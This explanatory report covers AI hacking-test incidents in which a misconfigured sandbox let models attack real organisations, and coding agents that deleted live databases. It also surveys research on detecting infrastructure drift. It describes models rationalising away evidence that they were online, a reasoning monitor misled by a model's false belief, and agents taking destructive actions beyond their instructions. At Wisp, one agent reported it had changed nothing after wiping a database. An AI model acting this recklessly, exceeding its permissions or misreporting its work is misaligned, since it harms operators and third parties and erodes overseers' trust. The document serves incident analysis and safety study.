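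Irregular recorded a domain name as unowned when it had an owner, the reverse of the problem with an abandoned domain. Even a correct entry of this kind can become wrong later. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so someone may register a name that an existing test already uses. It proposes to check names again before every run.

It is unclear whether that happened here. Irregular also attributes the match to "human oversight", and says that the domain was not widely known and that its first review did not identify it. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different explanations. One implies a failure of process, another an unavoidable limitation and the third an accident of timing. The domain's registration date would help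 to settle the matter, but the published accounts do not give it.

The right remedy depends on whether the domain is newer than the test. If it is, checking again before each run would have caught it. If the domain existed all along and the review missed it because it was obscure, the same review would probably miss it again. Looking up the exact name in the internet's directory of domains would work better, because the directory lists obscure names as well as famous ones. Internet standards also reserve a few endings, such as .test, that nobody can register, although a company with such an address would look less realistic.

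The name match was a less important error than the open connection, because on a sealed network the model could not have reached the real domain. The open connection was dangerous even without a name match. Anthropic mentions no such match in the incident with the harmful software or in the one in which the model stopped.

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

Anthropic's July report explains the open connection first as a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, and later as a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. OpenAI and Meta also use the word "misconfiguration". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the "misunderstanding" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's statement does not mention one.

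In a misconfiguration, both companies want the test to be offline and somebody fails to block the connection, whereas in a misunderstanding they have different ideas of what the test is supposed to be. For example, Irregular's notes might have described a test with internet access while Anthropic's prompt described one without.

Some evidence suggests a misunderstanding. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards, which left it ambiguous how these "typically internet-enabled" tests should run. Irregular argues in its post that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. It also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, which suggests that not everyone had agreed before.

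But Irregular also says it provided the access unintentionally, and it told the Wall Street Journal that Google's model was not supposed to have internet access. Lahav said in November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, and he cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. A single 34-hour run takes up about half of the longer period and more than two thirds of the shorter one, which leaves little time to check the network first.

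Both explanations may be partly right. If a firm's tests normally have internet access, someone has to take an extra step to isolate one, and that step is easy to miss when the request is vague and the deadline is close. This is a guess, but it fits the public statements better than either explanation alone.

An engineer who compared the network with Irregular's own specification would find a misconfiguration but could miss a misunderstanding. If the specification allowed internet access, the network would match it, and the discrepancy would appear only when someone compared the network with the developer's prompt. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run would have exposed either problem.

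### One scenario or several

Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, which contradicts Irregular's account of the open connection.

Irregular was most likely describing the name match, which did belong to one scenario. Its post concentrates on that case, but it also attributes most of the issues Irregular found to internet access controls, a broader problem. Irregular could have retired a single environment wrongly recorded as offline, but if the error came from a shared template or habit, it would need to check every environment built the same way. Its response suggests that it took the wider possibility seriously. It cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source in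 Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Constantin finds the single cause partly reassuring, reasoning that one badly configured test environment is a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would be a problem with what models can do. Woodward replies to Irregular that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Both points are reasonable. The common cause makes the incidents weaker evidence that four developers had each lost control of a model, but the owners of the affected systems still suffered separate intrusions.

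Having four large developers involved added little protection because all four relied on the same supplier's assurance that the network was closed. Each had its own staff and safety procedures, but that one false assurance was enough to defeat them all, just as one false inventory entry can defeat every safeguard that relies on it.

Nobody has published a total. Irregular's post uses phrases such as "a handful" instead of numbers, and earlier in August the firm refused to say whether other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google was one of those customers and already knew. Adding up the developers' announcements would not give a reliable total either, because Irregular says different models targeted the same domain, so one victim may appear in several announcements.

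Woodward also complains that the post gives no dates, no way to verify the fixes and no names of the people responsible for them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he told The Record. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details of what Irregular had repaired. These criticisms are fair, since a customer could not tell from the post which past tests had a wrong record. But The Record's article seems mistaken in faulting Irregular for not saying whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, since the post says that Irregular made sure of this.

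Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely. EconoTimes reported on 3 November that the paper still had no publication date, and it does not appear to have come out since.

### How rare the incidents were

Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 took place in Irregular's environments. Six affected runs would be fewer than 1 in 10,000 only if more than 60,000 runs took place there. With 30,000 runs, the rate would be 1 in 5,000. The two sources do not necessarily conflict, because Irregular's figure covers all its customers and may count incidents instead of runs.

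Both figures measure how often a model used the open connection to attack someone, not how often the inventory was wrong. If an environment had internet access but its prompt described it as offline, the record was wrong in every run, including the thousands in which the model stayed inside the simulation. The number of runs with a false description would be the best measure of how badly the inventory had failed, but neither company has published it.

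A gap that poses a 1 in 10,000 risk on average across all tests may also pose a far larger one in a test that is broken or too hard. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from the same test, in which the model struggled to reach its simulated target. The model that later stopped had also begun looking for targets online when it could not reach the intended one. Even at the average rate, thousands of runs per model make an eventual incident likely.

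Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they were rare and usually happened hundreds of steps into a simulation, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. These are good reasons not to rely on someone spotting a bad action in the logs, but they explain less convincingly why the open connection was missed, since any traffic to an outside address would have revealed it, whatever the model was doing.

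### How much the wrong record explains

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The models were ordered to attack and were falsely told that they were in a simulation. In Anthropic's view, they did roughly what a human expert with the same false briefing might have done, and the remedy was to correct the briefing and the network.

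In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement. It said that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that a longer investigation had found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the harmful software, behaved much the same when the researchers gave it clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when those signs were unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same material without the earlier context were much more likely to judge it real. The internal research model had stopped on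 its own in the actual incident but continued its attack in most of the reruns.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In the original runs, it had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The missing list of permitted targets therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for this model, and a more complete record might well have prevented the harm. The false statement about the network explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour.

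Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not apply to real networks, because the models correctly described the scenario as a simulation before they acted. But they suggest the same false record can be much more dangerous with one model than with another.

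The September account is more credible than the July one because it is less flattering to Anthropic and rests on experiments instead of a quick reading of the transcripts. The inventory error is still part of the explanation because it gave the models the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

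Telling the models that they had internet access, and changing nothing else, might have stopped Opus 4.7 but probably would not have reliably stopped Mythos 5. An accurate record would have helped the people running the tests more, because they could have closed the connection, monitored it or kept the filters on. Anthropic found that the filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth.

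The false description could also have misled a monitoring tool that Anthropic built afterwards, which reads a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried the tool on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated, without checking this against the network. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

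An accurate inventory would not by itself have prevented two other incidents that summer. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access when some of them targeted real people and organisations in late July, so it already knew that the connection was open. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an isolated test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw, which OpenAI could not have listed in an inventory.

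## AI agents in company systems: reports of damage from wrong records and permissions

The models in Irregular's tests were told to attack something. An agent with an ordinary job, such as setting up a website or checking a database, can also do serious damage when a record or permission is wrong. Five cases between December 2025 and July 2026 are documented in enough detail to examine.

A wrong record can lead to damage in two ways. The agent may act on it directly, for example by deleting a machine that a file wrongly lists as unwanted. Or the operator, the person or company running the agent, may rely on it when deciding what the agent can reach, and so give the agent access nobody meant it to have. In the first case someone has to correct the file, but in the second someone has to check the permission itself, and better documentation for the agent may not help.

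### DataTalks.Club: a missing file and its return

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on AWS. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

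Grigorev managed his infrastructure with Terraform, which uses a state file to track what it has already built. He thought this file was in shared online storage, but it was on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no existing resources listed on the new laptop and prepared to build the whole course platform again. He recalls in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so the agent started building while he was still wondering why there were so many. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

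Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it over the current one, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then suggested deleting everything in the state file with one command, which would be simpler than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev let it go ahead because he thought the file listed only duplicates, but it now listed the real platform. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and servers around it.

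Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", but the missing state file had only led to duplicate resources. Terraform deletes only what its state file lists, so if the file had stayed missing, the final command would have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone. The file that Grigorev restored seems to have been an accurate inventory of the platform. The mistake was about which inventory was in use, and in this case using the accurate one caused far more damage than using an empty one would have.

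Grigorev was calm at first because AWS backed up the database every night. The event log showed that night's backup, but the deletion had removed the backups as well, which he had not known could happen. AWS staff found a copy that his console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

Two simple checks would have exposed the mismatches. Comparing the state file with the AWS account before the first command would have shown that the file listed nothing while the platform was running. A list of the final command's planned deletions, made before it ran, would have included the course database. Grigorev had asked for such a list when the agent began removing duplicates, but apparently did not review one for the final command. He now keeps the state file in shared storage and runs Terraform's commands himself.

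### PocketOS: a key that allowed more than its owner knew

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the volume held the live data.

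The access key the agent used was in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know it could do anything more. The key gave access to everything in the account.

Crane complains that customers cannot limit Railway's keys at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment. But Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a key did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave a key too much access. This admission is fairly good evidence because it reflects badly on Railway. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a key works but not what it can do there. A key for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment, and might still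 have been able to delete the database. So even a careful customer may not have been able to create the key that PocketOS thought it had.

The company's inventory of backups was wrong too. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, as its documentation stated, so both were lost together. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had customers at their counters and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

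Crane published the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered all of it from copies it keeps elsewhere in case of disaster. Read alone, the post therefore makes the lasting loss seem worse than it was, though it does not exaggerate the disruption that weekend. Both Grigorev and Crane lost the backups they were counting on, and were lucky to get their data back from copies they could not see and could not have planned on.

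Looking up the key's scope or running a harmless test would have exposed the mismatch. One such test is using the key to request a list of storage volumes, which should fail if the key is limited to domains. Searching the company's files for stored keys would have shown that the agent could reach this one.

### Kiro: permissions broader than expected

In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, an Amazon service that shows cloud customers their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four unnamed people said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

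Amazon's public statement describes a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and attributes it to a "misconfigured role", not to AI. It does not confirm the 13 hours or the agent's decision. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

That phrase suggests that someone misunderstood what the role allowed. But Amazon has not published what the role was supposed to allow, or whether any written record of it was wrong. The record may have been accurate and someone may have made the role too broad, which would be a risky setting rather than an inventory error. In either case, comparing the role's permissions with what the task required would have exposed the problem.

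The loss seems to have been small. Amazon received no customer inquiries, and neither account mentions lost data. Employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that both incidents were user error, so the dispute seems to be about the second incident's effects, not whether it happened.

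Amazon's retail website had separate problems in March 2026. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) attributes a crash to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. If so, an out-of-date record can cause damage even through an agent that only gives advice. Amazon disputes much of the coverage, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

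### Two databases wiped by a comparison

Two accounts from July 2026 involve the same function of Prisma, a popular toolkit for managing databases. The function compares a database's structure with the structure on record, using a spare "shadow" database that it wipes at the start of every run. In both cases, an agent gave it the live database as the shadow database.

The blogging-software company Wisp discovered that its live database had been wiped when a returning user logged in and got a brand-new account. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* explains that someone had left owner-level credentials for the database in a forgotten working folder after an earlier debugging session. An AI agent running in that folder picked them up. Just before the wipe, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only" in its notes. Just afterwards, it reported that the database was healthy and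 that it had changed nothing.

Wisp found the command in the agent's saved session log, timestamped 14:32:39. The earliest new account in the emptied database was created 72 seconds later. Because these two sources agree, this is probably the best documented of the five cases, even though the company investigated itself and uses the article to promote its product. The article does not say how much data Wisp recovered.

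The agent's notes call the database "Prod", short for production, so the agent had not mistaken it for a test copy. It misunderstood what the tool would do. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out that the command's name suggests a comparison that changes nothing. The company made the inventory error, because nobody remembered that the folder still contained working credentials. Wisp found this stale permission after the wipe by searching developers' machines for stored database passwords, and the same search would have revealed it beforehand.

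The other database belonged to a personal website. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, Antipov (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 reset all 22 tables within about ten minutes. The developer had connected it directly to the live database and allowed it to fix problems with the structure. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from a folder of migrations, files that record each change to a database's structure. The folder was out of date and did not include two tables, one for blog posts and one for access keys, so Prisma did not recreate them. The developer lost users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports.

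Comparing the folder with the live database would have revealed the two omissions but would not have saved the data. Even with a perfect folder, Prisma would have wiped the database and brought back all 22 tables empty. The useful check would have been whether the database given as the spare was disposable. The developer also knew that the agent had access to the live site. This case is therefore mainly an example of a known risk that led to damage, and the inventory error made the result slightly worse.

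### Mistakes by the agent and by the operator

| Case | The agent's mistake | The operator's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Treated a list of the real platform as a list of duplicates | Made the same mistake, and thought the backups would survive |
| PocketOS | Apparently assumed that the storage belonged only to the staging environment | Thought the key could only manage domains |
| Kiro | Not established | Probably thought the role had fewer permissions |
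| Wisp | Assumed that the comparison would change nothing | Did not know that a forgotten folder held working credentials |
| Personal website | Treated the live database as disposable | Granted live access knowingly, with an outdated record of the tables |

DataTalks.Club is the only case in which an agent clearly caused the main loss by acting on an infrastructure record. Mistakes about access mattered at PocketOS and Wisp, and probably at Amazon. Five cases are too few to show which mechanism is more common, but they give some reason to check what an agent can access before working on the documents it reads.

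The losses at PocketOS and Wisp required mistakes by both the agent and the operator. If the key had really been limited to domains, the agent's wrong guess about the storage would have produced an error message. The agent would also have left the overly powerful key unused, at least that day, if it had shown better judgement. An operator can check the key in advance much more easily than the agent's judgement.

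### User error, product design or the model's judgement

The people involved blame different things, mostly in line with their interests. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames the tool's user. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blames Cursor and Railway. Madden (2026), who leads engineering on Prisma's toolkit, calls such losses "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* and presents the next version of Prisma as the solution. Grigorev is the exception, because he wrote that the incident was his own fault even though he teaches Terraform.

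Product design is a convincing explanation for the July cases, since two agents went wrong using the same function in quick succession. Prisma's documentation warned against using one database for both purposes, but the tool did not prevent it. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It also applies a migration only if the database is at the exact version where the migration is supposed to start, so a wrong record should cause an error instead of a loss. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database password from bypassing these protections.

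Railway's design also contributed to the damage. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The delay would have made PocketOS's loss much easier to reverse, even if the agent had still used the wrong key and made the same bad decision.

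Missing backups make a loss worse but don't cause it. They are also partly an inventory problem, since Grigorev and Crane both had backups on record but were wrong about what would happen to those backups.

The model's judgement is hardest to excuse at PocketOS, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and its instructions told it not to take destructive actions without a request. Crane relies heavily on a written confession in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent asked to explain its actions will give a plausible account whether or not it is true. Wisp recommends reading the session log instead.

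An agent's judgement can also be better than its operator's. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new website's Terraform setup separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had kept them separate, a command to delete everything in the new setup would probably not have affected the courses.

### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. The role would also have allowed an engineer to delete the environment, but that doesn't establish that an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

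Grigorev thinks he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he knows exactly what happens if you unpack the real state file into the working folder and then run the delete command. But he did not know that the agent had replaced the file. If one person had done all the work, they would probably have connected the two facts.

At PocketOS, a person working on a staging problem would probably not have taken a key from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab similarly says that people know the difference between staging and production even when the software treats them alike. A person seems more likely to have made the Prisma mistake. The documentation warns about it, and Madden says that people were wiping their databases with Prisma's reset command before agents did.

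A person with the same access might well have wiped Wisp's database, probably would not have deleted PocketOS's, and might or might not have interrupted Cost Explorer. These are guesses, because none of these accounts includes a fair test, which would give people and agents the same tasks, access and wrong records.

### Cases without a count of successes

People publish accounts of this kind when something goes badly wrong, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Agents that have the same access and finish their work don't make the news. Companies also have reasons not to disclose failures, so published cases may be a small and unrepresentative share of all failures.

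*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, a security vendor that sells products for controlling agents, started from 7,246 raw records, used Claude to sort them, and arrived at 188 confirmed cases of damage in companies' production environments. That would be a rate of about 1 in 5,300 if agents had performed a million tasks on such systems, or about 1 in 5.3 million if they had performed a billion. The count of incidents doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

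The individual accounts also repeat one another. Madden mentions a live database that a developer found empty in late July, which matches the case in Antipov's report, but all three descriptions of that case may go back to the same Reddit post. NASA's inspector general published a comparison of permissions, logs and records for the laboratory in California, but no outside investigator has done so for any of the five cases, and for now the details of what each operator believed come almost entirely from the operators.

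## Experiments on detecting and repairing drift

In most of the last five cases, the operators learned that a record or permission was wrong only after an agent had done damage. Several research teams have built tools to find such errors earlier, and some also correct the record. To test a tool, researchers usually change a system on purpose and count how many of the changes the tool handles correctly. This gives a success rate, which incident reports cannot provide.

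### How Terraform compares its records with the cloud

Terraform uses its state file to link each item in the configuration files to a real object, such as a server with a particular ID number. Early prototypes instead used labels attached to the cloud resources, but not every resource can carry one, according to *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's developer, HashiCorp.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform produces a plan before it changes anything. Terraform first queries the cloud provider for the current condition of every resource in the state file. It then compares the results with the configuration files and lists the changes that would make the cloud match the files, for an engineer to accept or reject.

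Suppose an engineer uses Terraform to build a private network, a firewall rule, a web server and a database. Later, colleagues change the firewall rule, delete the web server and create a test server, all by hand.

| Resource | What happened to it | Terraform's plan | Plan if the state file is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private network | Nothing | No change | Create |
| Firewall rule | Changed by hand | Change it back | Create |
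| Web server | Deleted by hand | Create it again | Create |
| Database | Nothing | No change | Create |
| Test server | Created by hand | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Terraform never queries the provider about the test server, because the server is in neither the configuration files nor the state file. If the other four resources matched the files, Terraform would report that no changes were needed, even with the test server running and connected to the internet.

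Without the state file, Terraform has no ID numbers to look up, so it treats all four declared resources as missing and plans to create them again. This is how the duplicates at DataTalks.Club arose. If the state file lists a resource that the configuration files do not, Terraform plans to delete it.

Some settings weaken the comparison further. Each query to the provider can take hundreds of milliseconds, so companies with large systems often skip the first step, and Terraform compares one record with another without checking the cloud. Engineers can also configure Terraform to ignore particular attributes. In an example from HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, Terraform reports that the infrastructure is up to date although a server runs a different system image from the one specified in the files.

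Since version 1.14, Terraform can search a cloud account for resources it did not build. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* explains that an engineer has to write a query for each type of resource, and that a query returns at most 100 results by default. HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* demonstrates a query for running servers in one region that have a label marking them as unmanaged. The query finds six servers, but it would miss an unmanaged server that nobody had labelled.

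Terraform can also treat a resource it cannot find as one that no longer exists. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that, with the wrong login details, Terraform may find none of the resources in its state file and remove them all from the file without confirmation. The machines keep running, but the inventory no longer lists them. HashiCorp recommends another command that lets an engineer review changes to the state file before Terraform makes them.

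### NSync: updating the files from a log of changes

In October 2025, Yang and colleagues presented NSync, which uses the cloud provider's log to find changes made by hand. A change made through Terraform, a dashboard or a script ends in a request that the provider can log, so the log can reveal the test server that Terraform's plan leaves out.

NSync first discards repeated attempts and requests that only read information. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. NSync then keeps only the lasting changes, so it ignores a server that someone created and deleted an hour later. Finally, an agent edits the configuration files to include these changes. It cannot safely test its edits on the live system, so it relies on a read-only report of the remaining differences and on a review of its own edits. It also keeps notes from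 earlier repairs to the same project.

The researchers tested NSync on five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from Amazon's guides to routine tasks, such as switching on monitoring for a server. For each change, a language model wrote a new version of the project's configuration files, and the researchers kept it only if it deployed successfully, which gave them 372 cases. In each case, they built the original infrastructure, applied the new version from a separate workspace, and gave NSync the original files and the log.

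The new version served as the answer key. A repair counted as correct only if Terraform, comparing the repaired files with the answer key, proposed no changes except adding existing resources to its state file. In 97% of cases, NSync produced at least one correct repair in three attempts, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent with the same model, files and log. NSync used about 470,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per repair, while the general-purpose agent used 690,000.

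The 97% overstates how well this would work in practice, because a company has no answer key to tell it which of three repairs is right. On a single attempt, NSync succeeded in 80% of cases and the general-purpose agent in 49%. At 80%, a company that ran NSync once for each of 20 unrecorded changes would get about four wrong repairs every day if that many changes occurred daily. The difference report would probably expose some of them. NSync used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a version using a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

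Most of the improvement seems to come from the difference report. On one project, removing it cut NSync's success rate over three attempts from 98% to 60%, close to the general-purpose agent's 57%. Condensing the log into a list of lasting changes saved tokens but did not make NSync more accurate. The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's ordinary plan, which treats the old files as correct, and it sometimes concluded that it should fix the drift by undoing the engineers' changes.

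NSync is built on the opposite assumption, that every change should stay. If the booking company ran it after the March outage, NSync would write the test server's open outbound path into the configuration files. The record would then be accurate, and a careful reader could notice the path and object to it. But Terraform would reopen the path if someone later closed it by hand. Yang and colleagues leave the question of whether to keep or reverse a change for future work.

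The log also has gaps. By default, AWS shows only the last 90 days of events, one region at a time, so the change made in March would no longer appear by July unless the company had set up a fuller log. Installing a program on an existing server may involve no request to the cloud provider, so NSync would be unlikely to find the forgotten program that publishes the booking company's software.

### RIVA: checking with tools that may be wrong

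The tools that agents use to inspect a system can also return false results. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a numbered machine is running by looking up its address in a stored list, which is a small inventory. If the addresses have changed, the list has an attribute error, and the tool contacts some other machine and reports that the intended one is healthy.

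RIVA, published in March 2026, divides the work between two agents. One reads the specification and chooses a property to check, such as whether a machine is reachable. The other writes a command, runs it and adds the result to a shared history. The first agent can reach a conclusion about that property only after the history contains a set number of results from different tools.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that sets up a small cloud system, introduces a fault and asks an agent to detect, locate or explain it. These tasks test fault diagnosis, which is only part of what comparing an inventory with a network requires. To simulate a faulty tool, the researchers made either the log-reading tool or the metrics-reading tool return an empty answer without an error message. They ran each task five times and compared RIVA with a single agent.

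| Agent | Success with working tools | With a faulty log tool | With a faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two faults, RIVA with two tools scored 50.0% and the single agent 27.3%. The faults had lowered the single agent's score by less than one percentage point, so there was little accuracy to recover, although Abuzakuk and colleagues describe the result as a recovery. RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than with working ones. The researchers suggest that losing the long, distracting logs sometimes helped the single agent. The same may be true of RIVA, or the difference may be chance. The faults did lower scores on some tasks, and RIVA's success rate at localization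 fell from 40% to 20%.

The researchers attribute most of RIVA's advantage when the tools work to dividing the work between two agents. But the version that needs only one tool per property also has two agents, and it did no better than the single agent, so the second check of each property seems to matter more.

With working tools, RIVA never needed more than 17 steps, while a third of the single agent's runs reached the limit of 45. RIVA used at most 38,000 tokens in a run, compared with 78,000 for the single agent. With a faulty tool, most RIVA runs used more tokens than the single agent's, but RIVA's maximum was still lower, at 50,000 compared with 90,000.

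If two tools each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of each other, both are wrong in 1% of checks and exactly one is wrong in 18%. When exactly one is wrong, the disagreement gives the agent a reason to investigate, although it does not show which answer is right. If both tools look up a machine in the same outdated list, they can give the same wrong answer. To check whether a test environment is really offline, an engineer could read the firewall's settings and also try to reach an outside address, because the second check does not depend on the first being complete.

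Requiring more checks fails when no more independent tools are available. AIOpsLab rarely offered a third way to check the same property, so RIVA kept trying until it ran out of steps. For controlling an agent, an inconclusive result is safer than a false assurance if someone treats that result as a reason not to start the agent.

An empty answer is also one of the easier faults to notice. The experiment did not test faults that produce a plausible wrong answer, as the stored address list in the researchers' own example would.

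### Missed alerts and plausible repairs

A tool that reports every change can produce more alerts than anyone will read. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes tfdrift, which sorts the differences Terraform finds into four levels of severity. The test covered 847 resources in more than 150 workspaces, each with its own Terraform files. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes, and reporting only those in the two highest levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17, a 73% reduction.

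The filter kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. Autoscaling, in which a system adds and removes machines automatically, accounted for 34 of the 62 changes, so a company that uses it less would probably see a smaller reduction.

Failed scans were a bigger problem. At first, tfdrift could not scan 80% of the workspaces because files with necessary settings were missing. Once tfdrift could find these files automatically, 85% of scans succeeded. If security changes were spread evenly across workspaces, scanning 85% of workspaces and catching seven in eight of the changes there would find about 74% of all security changes. A dashboard that showed no alerts for the unscanned workspaces would be misleading unless it also showed that their scans had failed.

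*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well three language models could repair known security problems in 70 configuration files for Terraform and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Every repair was valid code, but only 32–50% of first attempts removed the intended problem without introducing another. When the models could see the results of a security scan and try up to twice more, 68–92% succeeded.

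In one case, a model told to encrypt a server's disk instead removed the server's public internet address. A hurried reviewer might well accept this change because it looks like a security improvement, but it leaves the disk unencrypted. Even the 68–92% may be too optimistic, because the same scanner provided the models' feedback and determined whether they had succeeded. The files also came from that scanner's own test collection, so it could detect every problem in the test.

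### Removing permissions without breaking software

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions of 789 small cloud applications with the actions in their code. By their estimate, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. In total, the applications had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, but a few very broad grants account for much of that gap. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

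They then removed the excess permissions from five applications and ran the old and new versions with the same inputs. They report that 21 of 31 functions (small programs within an application), or 68%, behaved the same on AWS. These 21 include six functions that failed both before and after the change. Of the 16 functions that worked with their original permissions, 15 still worked afterwards. The remaining nine could not be deployed. In a local simulation of AWS, 23 of the 24 functions that worked before the change still worked after it.

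The researchers attribute one of the two new failures to the removal of permissions and the other to randomness in the application. In the first case, the function used a service through another company's software, which their code analysis did not follow. They also tried actions that the new permissions should not allow, and AWS blocked all of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies can remove many permissions with little disruption if they test the result.

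This method needs code that determines in advance what a program will do. An AI agent chooses its actions as it works, so a company would have to rely more on records of past use. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes an AWS tool that shows when someone last used a permission and drafts a narrower set of permissions from recent activity. The paper warns that the draft may be too strict. For example, a job that runs once a year could lose access it needs.

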